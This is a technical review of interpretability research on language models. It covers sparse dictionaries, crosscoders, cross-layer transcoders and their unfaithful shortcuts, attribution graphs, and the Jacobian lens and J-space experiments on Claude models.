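The dominant direction also leads to arbitrary latents. Call it v, and let u be any perpendicular direction of the same length. If one latent along v + u and another along v − u are active together, the u parts can cancel, which reconstructs v perfectly for any choice of u. TopK training limits only the number of active latents, so a single latent along v has no advantage as long as there are latents to spare. Different training runs produce different combinations.

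Switching off one of these latents can greatly harm the model's predictions, because the u part of the other latent no longer cancels. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by this harm. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second dictionary trained on the same activations, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In four models, removing only the parts perpendicular to v reproduced 88–100% of the average harm. This makes ablation an unreliable way to identify the right latents, since a latent can seem essential only because it cancels an error introduced by another.

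Delisle and Tan largely fixed the ranking by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match in another run, but only 44–68% of latents did across whole dictionaries. So many of the remaining differences between runs must have other causes.

Dictionaries for neighbouring parts of the model explain little of what a single dictionary misses. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of a layer 20 dictionary in Gemma 2 9B from the reconstructions of separate dictionaries for the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Each linearly predicted only about 6–10% of the error, though a nonlinear combination of the same latents might have predicted more.

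## Do dictionaries that span several layers recover the model's computation?

Dictionaries that span several layers can describe a model's activity with far fewer latents than separate dictionaries for each layer, and interventions have confirmed many of the connections these dictionaries reveal. But such a dictionary can predict every layer accurately while leaving out steps the model takes. The four main designs differ in what a latent reads and what it helps to predict.

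### Features that several layers build or share

Researchers developed these dictionaries partly because of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each build part of a feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) why this could easily happen in a transformer. All layers add their output to the same residual stream, so if a layer doesn't use the previous layer's output, the two effectively run in parallel. A model with more layers than a calculation has steps could therefore spread one step over several layers.

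One wide MLP block could detect, for every pair of input features, whether both are present, with several neurons contributing to each output feature. The same neurons could instead be placed in randomly chosen layers, with the inputs and outputs kept in separate parts of the residual stream so that no layer reads what another wrote. The network would compute exactly what it did before, but the neurons contributing to any one output feature would be spread over many layers.

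Features also persist in the residual stream after a layer has written them. Suppose two features are present in five consecutive layers, and MLP blocks combine them into a third feature that is present in the last three. With a separate dictionary for each layer, describing these features would take 13 latents (5 + 5 + 3), most of them duplicates, while a single dictionary for all five layers would ideally need three.

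### Two designs that reconstruct activations

The simplest design is one sparse autoencoder for all layers. Each layer's activation xₗ has its own list of active latents, zₗ, but the encoder, the biases and the decoder D are the same for every layer:

x̂ₗ = Dzₗ + b′

The dictionary still reconstructs each layer from that layer's activations alone, but a feature that keeps the same direction across layers should activate the same latent in each of them.

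Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over many texts, most latents were active at several layers, but for any one token a latent was often active at only one layer, which depended on the token. The variance of a latent's active layer was about a hundred times larger across tokens than for a single token. Latents spanned more layers in larger models, where activations at neighbouring layers are also more similar.

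One possible reason is that a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, so a shared dictionary treats it as several features. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with a linear map that translates each layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates. The results were similar, so a simple change of coordinates doesn't explain them.

The crosscoder allows for changing directions by giving each latent a separate direction in every layer:

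z = S(ReLU(E₁ᵀx₁ + E₂ᵀx₂ + … + E_Lᵀx_L + b))

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

A dictionary that spans L layers has a single list of active latents, z, for each token. This list is computed from the activations of all L layers together, and each layer has its own decoder that reconstructs its activation from z. A latent therefore represents whatever occurs on the same tokens in several layers, even if its direction differs between layers.

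In this basic version, called acausal, late layers help to reconstruct early ones. This helps find what layers have in common, but it can't show how an early layer produces a later one. Causal crosscoders restrict which layers a latent can read from or write to. In one version, each latent reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct only that layer and later ones.

### Two designs that predict what MLP blocks do

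A transcoder describes a calculation instead of an activation. It reads the input x of an MLP block and predicts the block's output y:

z = ReLU(Eᵀx + b)

ŷ = Dz + b′

The latents replace the block's neurons, so the strength of a direct connection between two latents no longer varies with the input. Suppose a latent in layer 5 writes along direction d, and a latent in layer 9 reads along direction e. Ignoring normalisation, the first latent directly contributes its activation times d · e to the second, and only the activation depends on the text.

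*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear map from the transcoder's input to its predicted output, so the latents need to account only for what the linear map misses. This version had a better combination of interpretability and accuracy than sparse autoencoders or plain transcoders at all three dictionary sizes tested.

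A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines this idea with that of the causal crosscoder. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

zₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖᵀxₖ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗz₁ + D₂ₗz₂ + … + Dₗₗzₗ

Here zₖ lists the latents that read layer k, and Dₖₗ contains the directions in which they write to layer l. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If six layers build a feature in parallel, a single latent can read the first of them and supply all six contributions.

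### Fewer latents for the same activity

In the first large comparison, Lindsey and colleagues trained one acausal crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer language model and a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. It also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model's activity on a token with the same reconstruction error. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

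The crosscoder's latents usually wrote most strongly to one layer and more weakly to surrounding layers, often across most of the model. Lindsey and colleagues note that this pattern is consistent with cross-layer superposition but could also result from amplification. Most latents' directions were more stable across layers than expected by chance but changed considerably, so the residual connections weren't simply copying these features forward.

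In a smaller experiment that examined computation more directly, a dictionary took the residual stream just before an MLP block as input and had to reconstruct both the stream and the block's output. Its latents fell into three groups: those present only in the stream, those present in both, and those present only in the output. The block had apparently just computed the latents in this last group. One of them responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents that each responded to one such word in particular contexts.

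### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model arrives at a particular output. They trained the transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They then replaced every MLP output with the transcoders' prediction and left the attention blocks in place, producing a "replacement model" made partly of latents.

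For the 18-layer model, the largest dictionary had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active per token on average. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original model's in 50% of cases. This test was hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up across layers, because each layer's latents receive input that earlier errors have already changed.

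To study a particular text, Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected the replacement model. They added each reconstruction error back as a constant and fixed the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected model reproduces the original's output on that text exactly, but it would do so with any dictionary, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right. The corrected model is useful because each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and errors. Drawing these contributions as arrows gives an "attribution graph".

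For the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph contained one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the latents for numbers ending in 6. The pathways for size were mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they did the same to the latents for numbers ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The interventions confirmed that the pathways are largely separate, but the graph didn't fully predict the results.

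Cross-layer transcoders generally produced simpler and more complete graphs than separate transcoders for each layer with the same total number of latents. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. For another text, paths that ran entirely through latents, with no unexplained errors, carried 61% of the influence on the output in the cross-layer graph and 37% in the per-layer graph. These two graphs scored almost the same (80% and 78%) on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for explaining some of each latent's inputs.

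These results don't show whether the model takes the shorter paths. One check was to switch off each latent in the graphs for 20 texts in turn and measure how later latents changed in the original model. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because with attention fixed, a latent's direct effect on another follows from their directions alone. The real test is whether the graphs also predict indirect effects correctly. If latent A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, but C should also fall if the graph is right.

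A more general test compared how the same small change affected later layers in the original and corrected models. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got much worse over further layers. Separate transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so by this measure the cross-layer version's shorter paths made it neither clearly more nor less faithful to the original.

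Switching off latents one at a time can also miss connections. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that in cross-layer transcoders, only about 185 latents on average had any effect when switched off in Gemma-2-2B, and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. Most had none, apparently because other latents could make up for the loss. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of similar latents together, often by more than was needed to switch them off, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Those experiments can confirm that a group matters, but they don't test each arrow in the graph.

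The graphs also treat attention as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the next word. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation in cases like this.

Other researchers have reproduced the method with mixed results. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint effort by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode to replicate and extend it. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied it to how GPT-2 compares numbers, which earlier work had traced by other means. The structure it found with a cross-layer transcoder was sensible but differed in places from the earlier account. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders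 Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that in an image model, cross-layer transcoders only matched or slightly outperformed separate transcoders for each layer, and that both did worse when they replaced every layer at every position.

### Do a crosscoder's latents really span several layers?

A crosscoder's latents can write to many layers while reading mostly from one or two. Demou and colleagues used two measures to check this in crosscoders trained on eight layers of the residual stream. The first, norm coherence, compares the lengths of a latent's eight decoder directions:

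norm coherence = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₈) / (largest n)

Here nₗ is the length of the latent's direction in layer l. The result is 8 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if the latent writes to only one layer.

The second measure, functional coherence, uses the same formula but replaces each length with the layer's effect on the latent. Demou and colleagues measured this effect by setting the layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input and recording the average relative change in the latent's activation. On average, norm coherence was above 7 but functional coherence was only about 2, so a latent's activation depended on far fewer layers than one would expect from its decoder.

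A functional coherence of 2 doesn't always mean that two layers matter equally. If removing one layer changed a latent by 70% and removing each of the other seven changed it by 10%, the effects would sum to 140%, and dividing by the largest would also give 2. Similarly, a low value doesn't prove that the feature exists in only one or two layers. Cross-layer transcoders read only one layer by design, and reading one layer may be enough to predict a feature in all the others because the stream carries features forward.

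Still, the latents that depended on one layer tended to respond to superficial features of the text. In one of the improved crosscoders described below, latents with a functional coherence of 1 responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words, while those with a value of about 7 responded to verbs of advocacy, supernatural beings, or US states and cities.

Demou and colleagues blame two aspects of the standard design. Each latent's weights in one layer are independent of its weights in the others, and the training loss doesn't penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. They therefore made two changes and called the result an "fmxcoder". The first ties the weights together. Instead of learning every encoder weight separately, the dictionary computes it from three small matrices:

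weight = Tr(AⱼBᵢCₗ)

Each coordinate j of the stream has a matrix Aⱼ, each latent i has a matrix Bᵢ, and each layer l has a matrix Cₗ. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. All latents share the same Cₗ, so learning how layer l relates to the other layers for one latent also affects the other latents. The decoder weights work the same way.

The second change randomly sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability during training, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct that layer. With eight layers, at least one is zeroed for about a third of tokens. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is zeroed, while one that reads several can still work.

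The two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither was enough alone. To see whether the latents had also become more useful, Demou and colleagues used them to classify texts by properties such as topic, language or the occupation of the person described. The table gives the average F1 score (maximum 100), which combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that were correct.

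| Model | Separate sparse autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Tied weights | Tied weights and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders scored much lower than separate autoencoders on three of the four models, but tying the weights raised their scores above the autoencoders'. Hiding layers was needed to make latents depend on more layers, but it lowered the score on every model, so the latents that spanned the most layers were not the best for classification.

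Both improved versions reduced the standard crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 25–50%, but on Gemma 2 2B their errors of 2.03 and 2.07 were still higher than the 1.58 of separate autoencoders. A language model judged 3 to 13 times as many latents meaningful in the version with both changes as in the standard crosscoder. That comparison left out the version with tied weights alone, so it doesn't show which change was responsible. Demou and colleagues warn that the judge was not always reliable, and they trained each version only once per model.

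None of these tests involved changing the model's activations. They show that the standard crosscoder was poor at finding features shared between layers and that a better design exists. But a latent that draws on eight layers still doesn't show what each layer did to produce the feature.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP block correctly by a method the block doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a small network that computes the absolute value of each input number:

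yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When the inputs were random, a transcoder learned this solution almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same point, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this point and produced the whole answer for it, although the network itself processes the point like any other input. The sparsity penalty favoured this memorised solution because it needs only one active latent for the point, while the ordinary solution needs three.

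The error shows up in the Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to a small change in each input. In the original network, a small increase in x₁ changes only y₁. In the transcoder, at the memorised point, it also changes y₂ and y₃, because all three outputs depend on the same latent. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorised latent disappeared, though some of the other latents still pointed in slightly wrong directions. Olah doubts that the Jacobians should match perfectly in a real model, where superposition adds many small responses that may not be worth reproducing.

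An ordinary transcoder has to predict the model one MLP block at a time, whereas a cross-layer transcoder's early latents can write directly to later layers. This lets the cross-layer transcoder combine the contributions of layers that build a feature in parallel, but it can also skip a step in the model's computation.

Lange and colleagues demonstrate this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper. They built a network with two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is either +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

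e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is +1 and b is −1, e is 1. If the signs are the other way round, f is 1, and if a and b are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When both pairs differ, the sum of the first four neurons is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise, the sum is at most 1 and i is 0. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

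Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer, so the dictionary had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table.

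The network's second layer depends on the first, and removing the connection between them breaks the network. Someone who read the cross-layer dictionary as an account of the network would instead conclude that the answer comes straight from the inputs, or that the two layers work in parallel. A pair of separate transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its second-layer latents read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. Separate transcoders can't skip this step, because only second-layer latents can write the second layer's output.

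### Why skipping is cheap

The training loss encourages these shortcuts, because a latent that is already active can write to more layers at little extra cost. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the sparsity penalty for each latent is

λ tanh(c‖d‖z)

where z is the latent's activation, λ and c are constants, and d contains its directions for all later layers joined into one long vector. Suppose a latent writes with strength 1 to each of 16 layers. The length of d is √16 = 4. Sixteen separate latents, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 16. The tanh function makes the single latent cheaper still, because it never exceeds 1. However many layers a latent writes to, its penalty can't be more than λ. In dictionaries that simply limit the number of active latents, extra directions cost nothing at all.

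The same calculation explains why the penalty is good at merging duplicates. One latent incurs a smaller penalty than 16, whether the 16 layers all carry the same feature or perform different steps. Lookup tables become impractical for more complicated calculations. If the toy network had to check ten pairs instead of two, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs would make the expression true, so a lookup table would need 1,024 latents, while the real calculation would take only 21 neurons. But a dictionary with millions of latents could still memorise many common cases.

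### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders take such shortcuts in real models, their early layers should have unusually many active latents. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer, and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones. When they trained separate transcoders under otherwise matched conditions, the number of active latents was similar across layers.

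In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the latents' total contribution to the most likely next token grew steadily from layer to layer when each layer had its own transcoder. With a cross-layer transcoder, almost all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but legitimate merging would also shift activity towards the early layers. If a feature first appears in layer 1 and later layers only amplify it, the design is meant to assign the whole feature to layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues give an example that could involve both legitimate merging and hidden computation. When the model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a path of seven steps, all through latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer. This made the graph much easier to read, but it hid a possible interaction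 in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer.

Lange and colleagues also looked for a specific step that the cross-layer transcoder had missed. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. With separate transcoders, the prediction came from two groups of latents, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in lists. The second group was also active outside the licence, at the expected place in 11 of 20 new texts containing lists of verbs and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

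They found no counterpart to this group in the cross-layer transcoder. Its graph ran mostly from latents for individual words in the first two layers to the final prediction, as if the model had memorised the phrase. The graph from the separate transcoders suggested instead that the model combined general grammar with some memorised information. The two graphs would therefore lead to different predictions about how the model would handle an unfamiliar licence.

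Nobody knows the true mechanism, so this comparison can't settle which graph is right. The intervention shows that the missing direction affects the verb's form, even in text the model can't have memorised, which is evidence against a pure lookup table. But the intervention doesn't show that the separate transcoders divided up the rest of the computation correctly.

### Does a skipped step matter if the predictions are right?

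Some readers of an early version of this work weren't convinced that the toy example showed a practical problem. One wanted to see the dictionary fail on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the toy network numbers other than +1 and −1. For example, if a is 3, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 3 and the network's output is 2, even though c and d are equal. There is no particular reason to expect a dictionary trained only on the original 16 inputs to reproduce this. The same reader asked whether separate transcoders would do better, and argued that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

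Lange agreed that the test was worth running and that a faithful dictionary should do well on it, but thought that a dictionary could do well without being faithful. For example, two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. No test of their answers could show which method each one uses.

Which view is right depends on what the dictionary is for. For predicting behaviour, good results on a wide range of unfamiliar inputs might be enough. But researchers need the intermediate steps if they want to know whether a model computed an answer in steps or retrieved a memorized one, or if they want to intervene on a step. Tests on unfamiliar inputs can also miss failures on inputs that researchers didn't think to try.

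Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function, so the dictionary's solution was valid. Lange replied that a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps. A third objection was that the dictionary for Gemma might have missed one latent, as any dictionary can. Lange answered that the training loss favours omitting latents of this kind. The toy example and the penalty formula support that, but the licence example is only one case, and it is still unclear how often real dictionaries skip steps.

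### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to the training method that they had not systematically tested. The most direct is to penalise each layer's direction separately, so that the penalty for writing to 16 layers is 16 instead of 4. Lindsey and colleagues had already used this kind of penalty in their 2024 crosscoder experiments. One researcher who tried it in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune.

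Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. This would prevent the longest jumps, but it wouldn't help with the toy network, where the skipped step is in the next layer. Training could also discourage large differences in the number of active latents per layer, though that might produce spurious latents for layers that do very little.

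Researchers can also test a finished dictionary by cutting the connection between two layers in the original model. If the layers build a feature in parallel, the later layer doesn't depend on the earlier one's output, so the cut should make little difference. If they perform successive steps, the calculation should fail. This test was easy in the toy network, where every value had its own direction, but in a language model researchers would first have to find the direction that carries the intermediate result. Accurate prediction can't replace the test, because a dictionary can reconstruct both layers perfectly in either case.

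## What appears when activations are read by their effect on later layers?

Reading a layer's activations by their effect on later layers brings up words for things a language model is computing but has not written, such as the intermediate results of a sum or the recognition that a scenario is a test. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe their method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It uses the Jacobian, the table of how small changes in inputs affect outputs, which Olah used to check a transcoder. The lens computes this table from a middle layer to the end of the model. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

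### From small changes to words

A very slight change to the activation at layer l and token position t also slightly changes the residual stream at the end of the model, both at position t and, because attention carries information forward, at later positions t′. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and the Jacobian holds the ratio for each pair of an activation coordinate and a final residual stream coordinate. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the ratios for one final coordinate at once, so there is no need to change the activation coordinates one by one.

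Gurnee and colleagues computed these matrices on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, similar to the text used for pretraining, and averaged them:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over all passages, all t, and all t′ from t onwards

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by Jₗ, which replaces all the remaining layers with a single linear step, and then apply the model's own final matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary:

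scores = W · norm(Jₗhₗ)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling. If we ignore it, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with one row of WJₗ, so each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in layer l. The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores.

A Jacobian from a single passage would mix up what a direction generally means with how the model uses it in that passage. When the answer to a prompt is the first letter of a country's name, strengthening the "France" direction makes "F" more likely. Few ordinary passages continue with a first letter, but many could go on to mention France, so averaging over many passages keeps the link to "France" and almost removes the link to "F".

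Averaging over later positions matters too. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" immediately, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that measured only the effect on the next word would therefore give "basketball" little weight.

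### Why a derivative differs from a regression

The logit lens and the tuned lens are older methods related to the Jacobian lens. The logit lens applies the final matrix directly to a middle layer's activations, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens fits a linear map at each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction, which makes it similar to the regressions neuroscientists use to predict activity in one brain area from activity in another.

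Of the three lenses, the tuned lens best predicted the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network. But the Jacobian lens was best at recovering intermediate concepts, which the model had to work out on the way to an answer, on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tested. On one prompt, it gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from an early stage without first giving "color" or "Mars". On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction.

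A regression can predict a later activation from an earlier one that has no effect on it, because it uses any correlation between them. Suppose a signal z at another token position determines a later activation y, so y = z. The activation at the current position is x = z + noise, where z and the noise have equal variance, and x has no effect on later layers. Regressing y on x gives a slope of 0.5, but the derivative of y with respect to x is 0, because changing x while holding z fixed does not change y. A derivative therefore avoids the common-cause problem that affects recordings from two brain areas.

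By Stein's lemma, the average derivative equals the regression slope if x follows a normal distribution and the target depends only on x. Gurnee and colleagues point out that neither condition holds exactly in a language model, where activations aren't normally distributed and the output depends on more than one of them.

Both the lens and a communication subspace rank directions by their downstream effects rather than their variance in the source, but the lens ignores variance more completely. In Wu and Pillow's example, reduced-rank regression ranked one dimension above another with twice the weight because the first had nine times the variance. The lens uses a derivative, which here equals the weight, so it would reverse that ranking. The lens also has a narrower target, since it measures only effects on words the model might produce, whereas the neuroscientists try to predict all the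 recorded activity of the next area.

### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions typically span the whole stream. When they do, no direction is orthogonal to all of them, so the lens can't divide the stream into a communication subspace and private dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues instead use sparsity to define the J-space, the set of all activations that are sums of a limited number of lens directions, usually no more than 25, with weights of zero or more. This set is a union of a huge number of cones, not a subspace. For example, if three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one is allowed at a time, the set is three rays from the origin. Adding nonzero points from two different rays gives a point between them, which is outside the set, while a subspace contains every sum of its points. With more directions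 allowed at once, the rays become cones.

Any activation then splits into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in this set, and a remainder. An approximate search finds the component. In effect, the J-space is a sparse dictionary for one layer whose entries are derived from later layers' responses rather than from reconstructing activations.

To estimate how many directions are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding them until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median count was about 25 in the middle layers. These directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, so most of a layer's activity lies outside the J-space.

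Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared among the readout's top 25 tokens at one or more layers, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. But after the model read a few animals from a list of 80, the readouts contained nearly the whole list, including animals it had not yet read. The model was apparently representing the category through many of its members.

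### Where the lens works

The lens gives meaningful words only from about 38% to 92% of the way between the first layer and the last. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and the last few layers contain little except the next token.

The noise could be a failure of the lens, because its linear approximation may not hold for early layers, which are far from the output. To look for a boundary without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something in the model changes at that depth, though early layers could still contain concepts that the lens can't detect.

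Within this range, lens directions connect unusually strongly to the weights on both sides. The next MLP block amplifies them about ten times as much as random directions, while it amplifies the directions in which individual neurons write hardly more than random ones. The test feeds the block each direction by itself, so the figure may differ on real text. The method also selects directions that later layers respond to, so some amplification is expected.

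In a second test, on individual neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they matched a few lens directions. They took six equal samples from different parts of the ranking and found which sampled latent was closest to each neuron's input weights. In the early layers of the range, the best-aligned sample contained the closest latent for up to 42% of neurons and the worst-aligned for 6%, compared with 17% expected by chance. Output weights showed the same order, but most strongly in later layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of the work, puts the difference in the number of connections at about a hundredfold in some parts of the network, which is a different measure from the tenfold amplification.

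A small group of attention heads also copies lens directions from one token position to later ones. Switching off the top 1% of these heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But it reduced how often the model could report a concept that researchers had added to its activations, from 54% of trials to 9%.

### Do ordinary dictionaries contain the same directions?

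Sparse autoencoders find some of the directions the lens picks out. Gurnee and colleagues projected each latent through the lens and checked whether a few words stood out from the rest of the vocabulary. After excluding latents that simply produce the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed. One latent that passed responded to limits and numerical ranges, even where the word "limit" was not about to appear. Those that failed included latents for the loop variable in code, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headers.

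In the first layers of the working range, the next MLP block amplified the best-aligned 1% of latents even more than it amplified the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses, because each lens direction has to correspond to a single token. The result also means that a dictionary trained on one layer had already found directions that later layers respond to strongly, though identifying them required information from those later layers.

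### Changing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also compared changes inside the J-space with equally large changes outside it, using concept directions they had found without the lens. For each concept, they took the average activation after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split the resulting direction into a J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder.

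The model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the chosen item with another along the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. A change of the same size along the remainder did so in 5%. The task may have favored the J-space component, because it required the model to say a word and the method selects directions that lead to words.

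Tests of unspoken reasoning are more informative. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contains "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

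In a similar experiment with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues again built directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, but only 6% when they also kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space in later layers.

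Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction works only because it partly points towards "eight". In Opus 4.5, the results 21, 42 and 49 for the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also reached the top of the readout in that order, and 42 got there about eight layers after 21.

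The same exchange can redirect several operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. This worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. It succeeded in 42 of the 48 country trials but none of the 48 number trials, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere or because their representations don't match the lens directions for number tokens.

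To see what the model could do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept directions for tokens the model was already likely to output next, so that the ablation would not just delete the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. At most positions in ordinary text, its next-token predictions changed much less than on the two-step questions.

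After the ablation, the model did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at writing summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets, and at answering trivia questions. The ablation therefore did not simply damage reasoning and spare memory. On school mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Information outside the J-space can still affect the output, so it isn't private in the neuroscientists' sense. After a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the correct width although no character count appeared in the readout, but the count did appear when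 the question required it.

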